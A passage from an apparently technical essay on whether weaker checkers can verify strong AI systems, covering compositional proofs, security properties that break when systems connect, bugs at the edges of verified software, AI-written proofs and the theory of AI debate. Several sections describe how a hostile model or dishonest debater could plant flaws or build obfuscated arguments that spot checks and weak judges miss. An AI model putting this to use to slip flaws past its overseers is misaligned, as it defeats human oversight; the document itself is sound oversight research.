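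Suppose A left out the unit and required only that the number be the force "in some unit". The proof about M₂ would now succeed, but the proof about M₁ would fail, because a speed can't be calculated from a force in an unknown unit. Leaving a necessary fact out of an assumption therefore stops the proof, whereas the procedure summaries that analysers use can hide a flaw when they omit a fact.

That protection depends on P. If P were only that the navigation module never crashes, both proofs would succeed without any mention of units, and the spacecraft would still drift off course.

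### When two parts rely on each other

The basic rule requires a proof that M₂ meets its guarantee without assuming anything about M₁. But many real parts depend on each other. A more permissive rule would conclude that both guarantees hold if M₁ meets its guarantee whenever M₂ does, and vice versa. Is that conclusion valid?

Martín Abadi and Leslie Lamport, two computer scientists, used a pair of simple processes to show that parts can each be correct without making a correct whole. Each process holds a number, initially 0, and repeatedly replaces it with a copy of the other's. Its specification says that if the other's number eventually becomes 1 and stays there, its own must too. Each process meets this specification, because it will copy the 1. But together the processes copy zeros for ever, so neither number becomes 1.

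If each promise is instead "my number is always 0", the argument looks just as circular, but its conclusion is correct. Both numbers start at 0, and the first to change would have to be a copy of a number that had already changed, so neither ever changes.

Jayadev Misra and Mani Chandy turned this observation into a sound rule in 1981. Each part must keep its promise for at least one step longer than the other has kept its own. Writing G₁(n) for "part 1 has kept its promise up to step n", the conditions are:

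G₁(0) and G₂(0); if G₂(n), then G₁(n + 1); if G₁(n), then G₂(n + 1).

Both promises hold at the start, so both hold at step 1, and therefore at step 2 and every later step. Abadi and Lamport later developed this reasoning into a general principle for combining specifications. It requires the assumptions to be *safety properties*, which rule out some bad event and so can fail only at a definite moment. A promise that something will eventually happen cannot be broken at a definite moment, which is why the reasoning did not work for the promise about reaching 1.

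The mistake also occurs in industry. *Compositional Reasoning Gotchas in Practice*, by Agarwal, Hylander and colleagues, lists circular properties among the pitfalls that can lead users of commercial chip verification tools to unsound results.

Separate reviewers writing in prose could easily make the same mistake. Suppose a shop's login and payment pages each rely on the other to check whether an account is blocked, so neither does. Each page's reviewer could truthfully report that the shop turns away blocked accounts provided the other page checks for them. Someone who combined the reports by counting approvals would miss the flaw, but tracing each condition to the page that is supposed to meet it would reveal it. This tracing seems well within the ability of a weak model, or of ordinary software if the reviewers write their conditions in a fixed form.

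### Secure systems that leak when connected

A system can lack some properties that all its parts have, even when nobody has made a false assumption. The best-known case is *noninterference*, the requirement that secret inputs have no effect on what public users see. When a system's behaviour is partly unpredictable, researchers use looser versions, which require roughly that whatever a public user sees could have occurred with any secret inputs. McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, showed that connecting two systems that are each secure in this sense can produce an insecure system.

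His example, slightly simplified, uses two machines. Each receives secret messages and sends an unpredictable number of secret messages of its own. At a stop signal, each publicly announces whether the total number of secret messages it has received and sent is odd or even. The public learns nothing from this about the messages that came in. If a machine announces "even", it may have received two messages, received one and sent one, or handled none.

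Suppose the two machines are connected so that each sends all its messages to the other, and only the first can still receive secret messages from outside. A single signal stops both. If three messages pass between the machines and one arrives from outside, the first machine has handled four messages and announces "even", while the second has handled three and announces "odd". Each message between the machines adds one to both counts, so the announcements differ only if an odd number of messages came from outside. The public can therefore tell whether the number of secret messages from outside was odd or even.

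Each machine was secure on its own because it might always have sent one more message that nobody else was counting. Once the two were connected, the other machine counted that message too. A reviewer would have been right to approve either machine on its own, and a list of units and formats at the boundary would have revealed no problem. McCullough proposed a stricter property, *restrictiveness*, which a combined system keeps if its parts have it.

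Whether noninterference carries over from the parts to the whole depends on how the parts are connected. Zakinthinos and Lee (1995) proved that it does when there is no feedback, meaning that nothing a part sends out can return to it. If the second machine sent its messages elsewhere, the first might not have counted them all, so a difference between their announcements would reveal nothing. Zakinthinos and Lee also gave a way to connect systems with feedback that preserves noninterference. This fits the view that the answer depends on the system's structure, although here the direction of information flow matters as well as the amount.

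### Properties that no single run can show

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) explains what sets noninterference apart. A *run* is one complete history of what a system does. Let T be the set of all runs a system can produce, and let P be the set of runs that satisfy some ordinary property, such as never writing to the network after reading a file. The system has the property if T ⊆ P, meaning that every run satisfies it on its own.

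A *hyperproperty* H is a collection of acceptable sets of runs, and a system has it if the system's own set of runs, T, is in H. Whether one run is acceptable may then depend on which other runs are possible. One example is an average response time under one second across all runs. Nobody can tell from one slow run whether the system meets that target.

In one of their examples, a system chooses unpredictably between printing 0, printing 1 and printing a secret bit. It satisfies a policy that the secret must not affect which values the system can print. A second system always prints the secret bit, which violates the policy. Yet every run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so a checker who judged runs one at a time and approved the first system would have to approve the second too.

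The second system became insecure because it lost some of its possible behaviours. Connecting McCullough's machines similarly removes the runs in which one machine sends a message that the other doesn't count. McLean (1996), in *A general theory of composition for a class of "possibilistic" properties*, notes that Abadi and Lamport's principle doesn't cover such properties. So the best general theorem for combining correct parts doesn't apply to some of the security questions an overseer would most want to ask.

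Reviewers can often avoid the problem by holding each part to a stricter policy. Clarkson and Schneider discuss one called observational determinism, which requires that any two runs that look the same to a public user at the start continue to look the same. A checker can prove a violation with just two runs, and removing possible runs can never create one. McCullough's machines would each fail this policy when checked alone, because their announcements vary unpredictably. However, reviewers would also reject systems whose public behaviour varies for harmless reasons.

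### Whether splitting a proof saves work

If each of ten parts can be in ten states, the system as a whole can be in up to 10 billion. Tools that explore every state soon run out of time or memory, whereas exploring the parts separately involves only 100 states. This is the main practical argument for assume-guarantee reasoning, but it leaves out the work of finding the assumptions.

For a long time people had to write these assumptions by hand. In *Learning to divide and conquer*, Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008) automated this with L*, an algorithm that learns a description through queries and corrections. The software proposes an assumption and checks whether it is strong enough to prove the first part correct. If it is, the software checks whether the second part satisfies the assumption. Each failure produces a counterexample, which either shows how to revise the assumption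 or reveals a real fault in the system.

Once assumptions could be generated automatically, Jamieson Cobleigh, George Avrunin and Lori Clarke could test whether verifying a system in parts worked better than verifying it whole. In *Breaking up is hard to do* (2008), they took systems made up of several concurrent tasks and tried every way of dividing each one in two. They used two verification tools, FLAVERS and LTSA, and made the systems larger by adding copies of repeated tasks. Splitting let the tools verify a larger system in only a few cases, and even then the system was only a few sizes larger.

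Cobleigh and colleagues called these results discouraging but preliminary. The results are evidence against the idea that almost any split will make a hard checking problem easy. They are weaker evidence about systems split into many parts, or systems whose designers chose the boundaries with verification in mind. An automatically learned assumption about a part can also be almost as complicated as the part itself, and then splitting the system doesn't make it easier to check.

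Experience with systems split by hand is more encouraging. Agarwal and colleagues, who worked at chip companies and a verification firm, report that designs of the size they meet in practice often need assume-guarantee reasoning to get satisfactory results. Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani also used it on large problems in *You assume, we guarantee* (1998), but found that success depended critically on building suitable "abstraction modules", which are simplified stand-ins for the parts surrounding the one being checked.

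The standard example of large-scale proof is seL4, an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls all the others on a computer. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), verifying its 8,700 lines of C code took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about 23 lines of proof per line of code.

The seL4 researchers divided the proof mainly by level of detail, linking an abstract description of the kernel to a more detailed one, and the detailed one to the C code. This required them to prove many facts about the state of the whole kernel. seL4 is therefore strong evidence that people can prove a complex system correct, but weaker evidence that they can do so by proving its modules separately. It may be most useful for checking by parts when other programs run on top of it, because a trustworthy kernel can keep those programs from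 disturbing one another and so provide the partitioning that Rushby describes.

### Proofs written by AI

Language models have since greatly reduced the work needed to produce proofs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) described a project with Theorem, a verification company, in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The work took a few weeks, compared with 20 person-years for seL4, though the seL4 proof covers far more of what the software should do.

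The proofs build on *fuzz tests*, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test can try only some inputs, but Claude proved that the test program would exit normally on every input under 64 megabytes, without a crash, memory error or failed internal check. Rocq, a proof checker, then confirmed the proofs.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the guarantees apply to 239 places where tests feed data into the libraries, so they do not cover code that those tests never reach. They also assume a single-threaded program with a fixed amount of memory, running on a model of Linux and of RISC-V, a type of processor. They do not rule out other bugs in the libraries.

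For interaction flaws, the choice of which property to prove matters most. A library can exit normally every time and still return a force in pounds instead of newtons, or contain a deliberate backdoor that doesn't cause a crash. The 239 guarantees also cover separate test programs, not a product that passes data from one library to another. The project is impressive evidence that proof now scales to many pieces of software, but showing that the pieces are safe in combination was outside its scope.

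A project at Google DeepMind came closer to that. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of libsignal, the reference software for Signal's encrypted messaging protocol. One property, forward secrecy, means roughly that someone who steals today's keys still can't read yesterday's messages. This is a property of the whole protocol, and the proofs connect it to the unmodified machine code that runs on a device. The work goes well beyond checking whether each function crashes, and it shows that AI systems can now prove properties that depend on many parts working together.

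The division of labour is close to what an overseer of untrusted models would want. A person guides one agent in writing the specification. Other agents write proofs, and the proof checker accepts only those that show the software meets the approved specification. Nobody has to read or trust the roughly 6.5 million lines of proof the agents produced, but people do have to trust about 26,000 lines that state what the software should do and how the processor behaves.

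That reduces the amount to review by a factor of about 250, but 26,000 lines are still a lot to understand, and a mistake in one definition can undermine a statement that uses it thousands of lines later. Weak models could divide these lines among themselves, but they could again miss flaws that lie between parts.

### Faults at the edge of a proof

Several studies have looked at what goes wrong in formally verified software. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems in which several servers keep copies of the same data. Keeping the copies consistent when servers crash and messages go missing requires a complicated protocol, and each system came with a proof that its code followed the protocol.

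In more than eight months of looking, Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs, all of them where verified code met something else. Eleven were in or around the *shim layer*, the unverified code connecting the verified part to the network, the disk and the operating system. Two were in specifications, three were in the verification tools, and none were in the verified protocols themselves.

Protocols are hard to get right without proof. In a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems, the same researchers found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They warned against directly comparing bug totals for verified and unverified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs where the proofs applied is good evidence that the proofs worked.

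Most of the shim-layer bugs were broken assumptions of the kind that appear as A in the basic rule. Verdi's server was written as if one read from the network would always deliver a complete request, and it crashed when only part of one arrived. Chapar's algorithm required a reliable network, but its servers communicated by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. As a result, a user could see a reply but not the request that had prompted it. In both systems, the developers had proved ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩, but nobody had proved that M₂ satisfied A.

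One crash occurred in code generated from the verified part. When another server had fallen far behind, a function that listed the entries it was missing ran out of memory. The proof established that the function would produce the right list, but it didn't cover memory use.

The specification faults were less obvious. IronFleet's servers recognised repeated requests and carried them out only once, but its specification didn't require this. The researchers disabled the feature by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew of the omission and didn't consider it a bug, since their definition of correctness left the handling of repeated requests to the application. Either way, a user who knew only that the system was "verified" could easily have expected a guarantee that the specification didn't include.

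Two of the tool faults interacted to disable the checker. Incompatible libraries made IronFleet's prover crash, and the software that ran the prover failed to detect the crash message and reported that every program had passed, including programs that contained plainly false claims.

Fonseca and colleagues attribute the strength of the verified parts to redundancy. A fault survives there only if the developers make a mistake in the code and a matching one in the specification or the tools, which is unlikely to happen by accident. A hostile author who wrote both the code and the specification could plant matching flaws in both, which is a good reason to have someone else write the specification.

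"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" describes a set of tests aimed only at specifications, tools and shim layers, which detected 13 of the 16 bugs the study found. These parts typically came to a few hundred lines, so a group of weak checkers could probably do much of this testing if someone told them which assumptions to test. The study covers only three systems, and nobody knows how many bugs its searches missed.

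Later cases follow a similar pattern, but they also show that verified code can be wrong if its specification is wrong. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) describes 13 vulnerabilities in two cryptographic libraries that their developers had presented as formally verified. Nine were in code without proofs. One of these resembled the pounds and newtons mismatch, in that different versions of the code ordered the bytes in a number differently, which caused real decryption failures in Signal. The other four vulnerabilities were in the verified specifications and proof code, and included a wrong constant.

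*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blog post by kirancodes, describes a compression library that ten AI agents had written and proved correct. Another AI agent, which didn't know about the proofs, ran more than 105 million tests on it. The agent found no memory faults in the verified code, but it found one in the software that every Lean program depends on, and another fault in a part of the library that had no proofs.

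Engineers can deal with such edges by writing down every assumption so that someone can test it, or by extending the proof to cover more of the system. Kanig, Chapman and colleagues argue for the first approach in *Explicit Assumptions* because engineers almost never apply formal verification to all of a system's code. As an example of the second, Leip (2026) describes in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* a proof that covers everything a Linux process does while it runs one complete program, including the standard library. Because the proof is about machine code, nobody has to trust the compiler that produced it. People still have to trust the processor, and the proof doesn't cover the other programs that the process works with.

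### When every component meets its specification

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, wrote with Dulac and Marais about accidents in which every component works. She develops the point in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), where she treats safety as a property of the whole system that engineers can't establish by showing that each component is reliable.

One of her cases is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The lander had sensors in its legs to detect touchdown, and its software was supposed to shut down the engines when they did. But the jolt of the legs unfolding, high above the surface, could also trigger the sensors briefly. Investigators concluded that the software had most likely treated this signal as a touchdown and shut down the engines too early, so the craft fell the rest of the way.

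The brief signal was normal for legs of that design, and the software did what its programmers understood it should do with a touchdown signal. Leveson concludes that the legs and the software both worked as specified, and that the fault lay in a design that didn't account for how they would interact.

Assume-guarantee reasoning could in principle have caught this. The software was safe on the assumption that the sensors gave a signal only on the ground. An engineer who tried to prove that assumption from an accurate description of how the legs unfold would have failed, but the proof would have succeeded if the description had left out the jolt. A proof shows only what follows from the description, so someone has to test real legs to find out whether the description is true.

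## Whether weak checkers can find a flaw that nobody can locate: the theory of debate

A proof checker can check only what someone has stated exactly. It takes judgement to decide whether a description of a lander's legs is accurate or whether a design is sensible. *Debate* is a method for checking claims like these. Two strong models argue for opposite answers, and a weaker judge picks the winner after looking at a small piece of the argument. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed it in *AI safety via debate* (2018) as a way to train models whose work people can't evaluate directly. Their judge was a person, but a trusted weaker model could fill the same role.

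### One path through the argument

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from software. One model proposes a large change to a program, and another looks for faults in the change. The critic objects that a certain function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The proposer traces the function step by step and defends the value. The critic then objects that in one step, a call to a library, the library doesn't behave as the proposer claims. The proposer cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the version in use differs from the documented one. The judge can now look up the version and settle the dispute without understanding the rest of the change.

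This fault is an interaction flaw, since the function and the library may each be fine alone. A weak judge can confirm it by checking one fact, but only because a strong model, acting as the critic, made the connection and pointed the judge to that fact. Debate therefore leaves the hardest part of the joining step to strong models and relies on competition between them to keep them honest.

The full case for or against the change is a tree, in which each claim rests on subclaims, which rest on further subclaims. The tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but a debate follows only one path from top to bottom. Irving and colleagues compare this to Go. An amateur can't evaluate professional moves but can count the score at the end of a game, and the result is evidence about which player's moves were better.

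All this depends on their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They thought experiments were needed to tell whether the claim holds in any particular setting.

### What unlimited debaters could settle

A method runs in *polynomial time* if its number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of the question. *PSPACE* is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can answer with memory limited in the same way, even if it needs an exponentially long time. It includes problems such as playing Go perfectly with a limit on the number of turns, and simulating a physical process for an exponential number of steps.

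Irving and colleagues showed that a polynomial-time judge can get the right answer to any PSPACE question from a debate, provided that both debaters play perfectly. Call the debaters Alice and Bob. Alice can win on question q if

∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ ∀x₃ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, x₃, …) = 1.

In words, Alice has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever Bob replies (x₁), she can answer with x₂, and so on, until the judge H accepts her answer. Without debate, the judge can answer only questions it can work out alone. Each extra turn lets it answer harder questions, and a polynomial number of turns is enough for any question in PSPACE.

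Counting primes shows how this works. There are 31 primes from 1 to 128. Suppose Alice claims there are 32. She must also say how many are in each half of the range, and her two numbers have to add up to 32, so at least one is wrong. If she gives 18 for the lower half and 14 for the upper, Bob picks the upper half, which has 13. Alice then has to split 14 between the two halves of that range, and Bob again picks a half with a wrong count. After seven splits only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. For the numbers up to about a million, 20 splits would be enough.

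The joining step here is addition, which the judge can do in every round. The theory assumes that a similarly simple rule always exists, one that gives the right answer about a claim whenever the answers about its subclaims are right. Under such a rule, if two modules clash, at least one subclaim must be false, such as "these modules use the same unit". An argument that never mentions units would break the rule, so someone has to notice the omission.

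Bob also has to know which half is wrong. That is easy for a small range, but nobody could count the primes among numbers hundreds of digits long. Irving and colleagues called their results "analogies only" and did not expect real models to solve everything in PSPACE.

### A false claim with no visible fault

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reports what happened when people debated under rules like these. One problem was that a dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading in combination, while the honest debater had to pick a single claim to dispute. The researchers fixed this by adding a question to each round about which overall answer was better given the claims made so far, so that the debaters could argue about how the claims combined to support an answer.

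They had no fix for another problem, the *obfuscated argument*, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is false but neither can find the flawed step. Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. A computer can quickly establish that a number is not prime without finding its factors. For example, every prime p divides 2^p − 2. Dividing 2^15 − 2 by 15 leaves a remainder of 6, which shows that 15 isn't prime without identifying its factors, 3 and 5. Factoring RSA-2048 is much harder, and no known method does it efficiently on an ordinary computer.

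Suppose the dishonest debater claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factors, and supports this with two smaller claims: that it has none below some number X, and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of the smaller claims is false but can't tell which. A debater who could reliably tell could keep splitting the false claim in the same way and would soon find a factor.

The honest debater can instead present a proof that the quick test is reliable, but the dishonest one can reply that some step of that proof must be wrong, without knowing which. The two arguments look almost the same to the judge. Both are long, and in each, one debater is confident in every step while the other insists there is an error somewhere. If the judge checks a few steps of either argument, those steps will nearly always be correct.

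Barnes and Christiano didn't think this example would defeat debate, because an honest debater might convince the judge that an error in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor. They were more worried by the physics debates, on problems such as an iceberg, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could build an obfuscated argument for every question they had studied. They saw no easier way to find the faults than looking at every step.

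Honest arguments were also long and fragile. In two partial examples, each tree was less than half filled in and already had around 30 claims. The largest disagreement about any claim at the bottom of a tree was between roughly 100% and 96%. Judges often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which was probably unrealistic.

This is suggestive evidence, though the researchers gave no success rates and had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the faults. It also fits a common experience in software, where an engineer may be sure from long practice that a design will cause trouble but be unable to say which part will cause it.

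They concluded that people can trust an argument only if a random search would find its faults. This is true if the argument is small, or robust enough to be wrong only when many of its steps are wrong. In complexity terms, this lowers the hope for debate from PSPACE to a class called MA, roughly the claims whose proofs realistic debaters could write out in full for a judge to check. They believed that many important decisions can't be justified by arguments this small or robust, and that iterated amplification, which also relies on splitting questions, probably has the same limitation.

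### Why spot checks fail

Suppose an argument has 10,000 steps, one of which is wrong. A judge who checks 100 steps at random has a 1% chance of finding it, and would have to check 5,000 for an even chance. A debater who knew where the wrong step was could lead the judge to it in about 14 choices, each time picking the half of the remaining steps that contains it. A debater who guessed which half to pick each time would reach it in about one debate in 10,000.

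The same 100 checks are much more likely to find an error when more steps are wrong. If 100 of the steps were wrong, the judge would find at least one about 63% of the time. If 1,000 were wrong, the chance of missing them all would be 0.9^100, or about 1 in 38,000.

Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, built on this to remove the need for a second debater. They criticise debate for assuming that two models are equally able and that one is truthful. Their methods use one untrusted model and a checker, and apply to *robust* computations, whose result stays the same even if a small share of the judgements behind it are wrong. If errors in up to 1% of the judgements cannot change the result, a false result means that more than 1% are wrong. About 300 random checks would then find an error at least 95% of the time, however long the computation.

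But they also cite a proof that no such method can work for every computation. Intuitively, if the result depends on every judgement being right, the checker has to check them all. Chen and colleagues suggest that people could make many tasks robust by rephrasing questions or by asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against mistakes by the human judges, but it can't make a program safe if one of its modules is dangerous.

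For exactly defined problems, the PCP theorem offers a way round this. It shows that a prover can rewrite a solution so that a checker gets useful evidence about all of it from three randomly chosen bits. The rewriting spreads any error widely, so a small sample has a reasonable chance of hitting it. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that this fails when a computation relies on a *black box*, something that answers questions but nobody can look inside. Theorists of debate treat human judgement as a black box.

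### Writing the whole argument out

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed a kind of debate that works even though the debaters have realistic limits. In its simplest form, one debater, Alice, writes out her whole argument in steps that a person could judge. The other, Bob, points to one step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob wins if the step is wrong, and Alice wins if it is not.

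*Doubly-efficient debate* is so named because it limits the work of both the judge and the honest debater. The judge answers a fixed number of questions, however long the argument becomes. The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than doing the task would take, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

Obfuscation doesn't work here because Alice can't leave any step for later. Bob can go through every step, and each is simple enough to judge, so he will find the wrong one. A person deciding whether to approve a legal contract, for example, needs to read only a small, fixed number of its sentences. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), a discussion of the same work, mentions Robert Moses, a New York official who gained enormous power from a few key phrases in laws he drafted, which legislators passed without noticing those phrases. An equally skilled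 drafter working against him might have pointed them out.

The drawback is that someone has to write the full argument. A model may reach an answer through shortcuts learned in training, and an argument that people can follow may be much longer. If the argument's length grows as the square of the model's own work, 10,000 steps of work would require an argument of 100 million steps. For a software change, Alice would have to document how and why every piece of code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible objection in advance. To cover interaction flaws, she would presumably have to include every way the pieces could affect one another.

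If Alice writes a short version and expands only the steps that Bob disputes, she can again state steps whose truth neither of them knows, and obfuscation returns. One proposed remedy was for Bob to test her with questions of the same kind whose answers he secretly knew. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes and ask a fresh copy of Alice about the factors of the product. If the copy confidently denied a factor that Bob knew was there, he would have shown that it claimed to know something it didn't. But for some problems Bob can't produce such test questions, and the discussion gives counterexamples from cryptography.

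### Asking for probabilities

*Prover-estimator debate*, developed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, no longer requires Bob to find the false step. Alice, the prover, splits up claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. The debate goes as follows:

1. Alice answers the original question, and Bob gives a probability that the claim is true. Alice gets a small initial reward if her answer matches a random draw from that probability.
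2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another.
4. Trusted software draws a set of answers from Bob's probabilities and applies the joining rule to them. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
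5. Alice picks one subclaim, and the two of them repeat the process from step 2.
6. When the remaining claim is simple enough, the judge decides whether it is true. Alice gains or loses according to how far Bob's probability was from the truth and whether she named the right direction.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The possible rewards grow with each round, so an honest Alice can recover from early losses when the judge finally assesses Bob.

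Suppose Alice falsely claims that a large number has no factors. She splits the possible factors into four ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Exactly one of these four subclaims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 75% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false. This agrees with the 0% he gave the original claim, so Alice can't accuse him of inconsistency.

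Alice now has to pick a range. Assume for simplicity that the judge can settle the question about one range. If Alice calls Bob's 75% too low, she gains 0.25 when the range has no factor, which happens three times in four, and loses 0.75 when it has one. On average she gains

¾ × 0.25 − ¼ × 0.75 = 0.

She could do better only if she knew more than Bob about where the factor was, and an obfuscating debater has made sure that she doesn't.

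### What the theorem promises

The main theorem establishes *completeness*, meaning that an honest Alice with a correct argument can win, and *soundness*, meaning that a dishonest Alice cannot win reliably. Let d be the number of levels in the debate and ρ a measure, explained below, of how fragile the argument is.

Completeness holds if Alice can answer every subclaim correctly and her way of splitting the claim is stable enough. On nearly all such questions, her expected reward is then at least 1/ρ^(d+1), however powerful Bob is. For soundness, let p be the share of questions that Alice answers correctly. Whatever her strategy, there is a Bob who needs computing power comparable to hers and who keeps her average reward to at most

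p/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a margin that Bob can shrink by using more computing. If Alice is right 60% of the time, she can expect at most about 60% of an honest prover's reward. Training her to earn more should therefore push her towards correct answers, and developers can use her average reward to check whether the training has worked.

The promise holds only on average over many questions, so Bob might still lose on a particular one. Bob's computing needs also grow about eightfold with each extra subclaim, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time. The theorem shows that a good Bob exists but gives no practical way to find him, because the procedure in the proof relies on already knowing the true answers. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) stress that training may not find a winning strategy even when one exists, and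 prove that a few errors by the judge can cause many more errors in what the debaters learn.

### How much one mistake can change

*Stability* measures how easily errors in the subclaims can overturn the conclusion. Let z be the correct answers to the subclaims, and z′ a version with random errors in which each answer has at most a probability ε of being wrong. The errors may be connected in any way. If M is the joining rule, the split is ρ-stable when, for every ε,

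P[M(z′) ≠ M(z)] ≤ ρε.

Suppose 400 of 600 studies support a drug, and the claim is that more than half do. The claim is false only if at least 100 of those 400 studies, or a quarter, are wrong. To overturn the conclusion every time, the 400 studies must therefore have an average chance of at least 25% of being wrong, which gives ρ = 4.

Suppose a claim is true only if all 100 of its subclaims are true, and someone picks one subclaim at random and makes it false. Each subclaim then has a 1% chance of being false, but the claim is always false, so ρ = 100.

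An earlier version of the paper had an error in its main theorem, which Chen, Li and Xun, the three newest authors, found and fixed. The old definition of stability used *conditional* probabilities, the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to others. The corrected definition, in the July 2026 version, uses *marginal* probabilities, the chance that each subclaim is true taken alone. In the case of 100 subclaims, each marginal error is only 1%, but once you know that the first 99 subclaims are true, the last one is certain to be false. A definition limited to small conditional errors would leave out such cases, so the corrected condition is probably harder to meet.

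An honest Alice needs stability to win, but Bob can defeat a false argument without it. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025), which announced the original version, likewise presented stability as necessary for the method to be useful, but not for it to be safe. When every way of splitting a true claim is unstable, Alice loses even though she is right, because the judge can't distinguish her argument from an obfuscated one.

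### The best possible spot check

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) simplifies the method. Alice splits a claim into subclaims and gives an answer for each. Bob calculates ρ, the fragility of her argument, and she loses at once if it is above an agreed limit. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, using probabilities from the same calculation. They repeat this until they reach a claim the judge can check.

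If Alice's original answer is wrong, each random choice has at least a 1/ρ chance of following the error downwards, so after d levels the judge catches her with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. A tree with three levels and 99 subclaims per claim has 970,299 claims at the bottom. If each joining rule has ρ = 4, one debate catches a false answer with a probability of at least 1 in 64, and 300 debates catch it more than 99% of the time. If every subclaim has to be true, ρ is 99, and the chance that one debate catches a false answer can be as low as 1 in 970,299, the same as for picking a claim from the bottom at random.

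A claim can also be fragile because its evidence is close to the threshold. If Alice needs a majority and says that 50 of 99 papers support her, one bad paper overturns the result. Bob would have to check all 50, so the rules let him object instead. Li and colleagues argue that people should be suspicious of any argument that combines such fragility with fuzzy judgements.

This version improves on prover-estimator debate because it works for each question, not just on average, and because honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. It also demands less of Bob, who needs to understand how the argument fits together but doesn't need to know which of its claims are true. A fairly weak model might be able to do that.

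Li and colleagues also proved that no method can do much better if it treats human judgement as a black box. Any such method needs a number of judgements roughly proportional to ρ^d, even if it can see the entire tree and has an honest Bob to help. The proof assumes that the claims at the bottom of the tree are all different. So checking 100 steps out of 10,000 gives a poor result because, when everything depends on every step and nobody knows where to look, any method has to check most of them.

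### How much this solves

Commenting on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Beth Barnes praised the mathematics but thought it should not much change people's views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for recursive schemes. Anyone can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She had always thought the difficulty was completeness, meaning how to accept honest arguments that look like obfuscated ones, and she didn't think the new rules solved her original examples.

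Jacob Pfau, a researcher who has worked with Irving, suggested that the result should still significantly change the views of most people who knew of the problem, since many of them hadn't realised that it threatened only completeness. Both seem right about different things. A method that rejects false arguments with reasonable effort helps an overseer who mainly fears approving a dangerous system. But if weaker models are to match a strong one at telling safe systems from unsafe ones, rejecting a safe system is also a failure.

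Barnes saw some reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments may be hard to construct for most questions, or debaters may usually be able to find a compact, stable argument for what they know. She thought the people in her physics debates might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. A future method might also detect whether the debaters could find a flaw if one existed. Irving agreed and wanted more experiments with people. The correction to the theorem came after this exchange and does not resolve Barnes's objection.

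Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues also hope that important claims fall into two groups. Some, like mathematical proofs, depend on every step being correct, and a proof checker could handle those. Others, like scientific findings, rest on a lot of uncertain evidence, and debate could handle those if there is enough of it. The hard cases would be claims that depend on every step and also need human judgement.

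Arguments that a whole system is safe may well be of that kind, though none of these papers settles whether they are. The simplest such argument for a program with 200 modules consists of the claims that each module is safe and that no two modules clash. That makes 20,100 subclaims, and a single false one makes the program unsafe, so ρ is 20,100. A hostile author needs only one flaw and would presumably put it where neither debater could find it.

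Engineers can sometimes build a system so that a more stable argument is available. Suppose a program can do harm only if three safeguards all fail. If each has at most a 1% chance of failing, the chance that all three fail is also at most 1%, however closely their failures are connected, so ρ is 1. Someone still has to establish that harm requires all three to fail, which is a claim about how the parts of the system interact. The argument depends on that claim, but checkers could give it far more attention than they could give each of 20,100 claims.

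## Who connects the pieces: evidence from finding software vulnerabilities

Debate works only if someone can raise the right objection. In computer security, we can see how well models do this on real programs, where researchers can often confirm an objection by making the program crash. In 2026, several companies argued over whether small, cheap models could find the same *vulnerabilities* as a strong one. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do what its owners meant to prevent. Nearly all of these companies sell AI models or security products, so their choice of tests matters as well as their results.

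### How minor faults add up

An *exploit chain* is a set of vulnerabilities, often minor ones, that an attacker can combine to do serious harm. MITRE's *Chains and Composites*, part of a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes chains in which one weakness creates the conditions for another.

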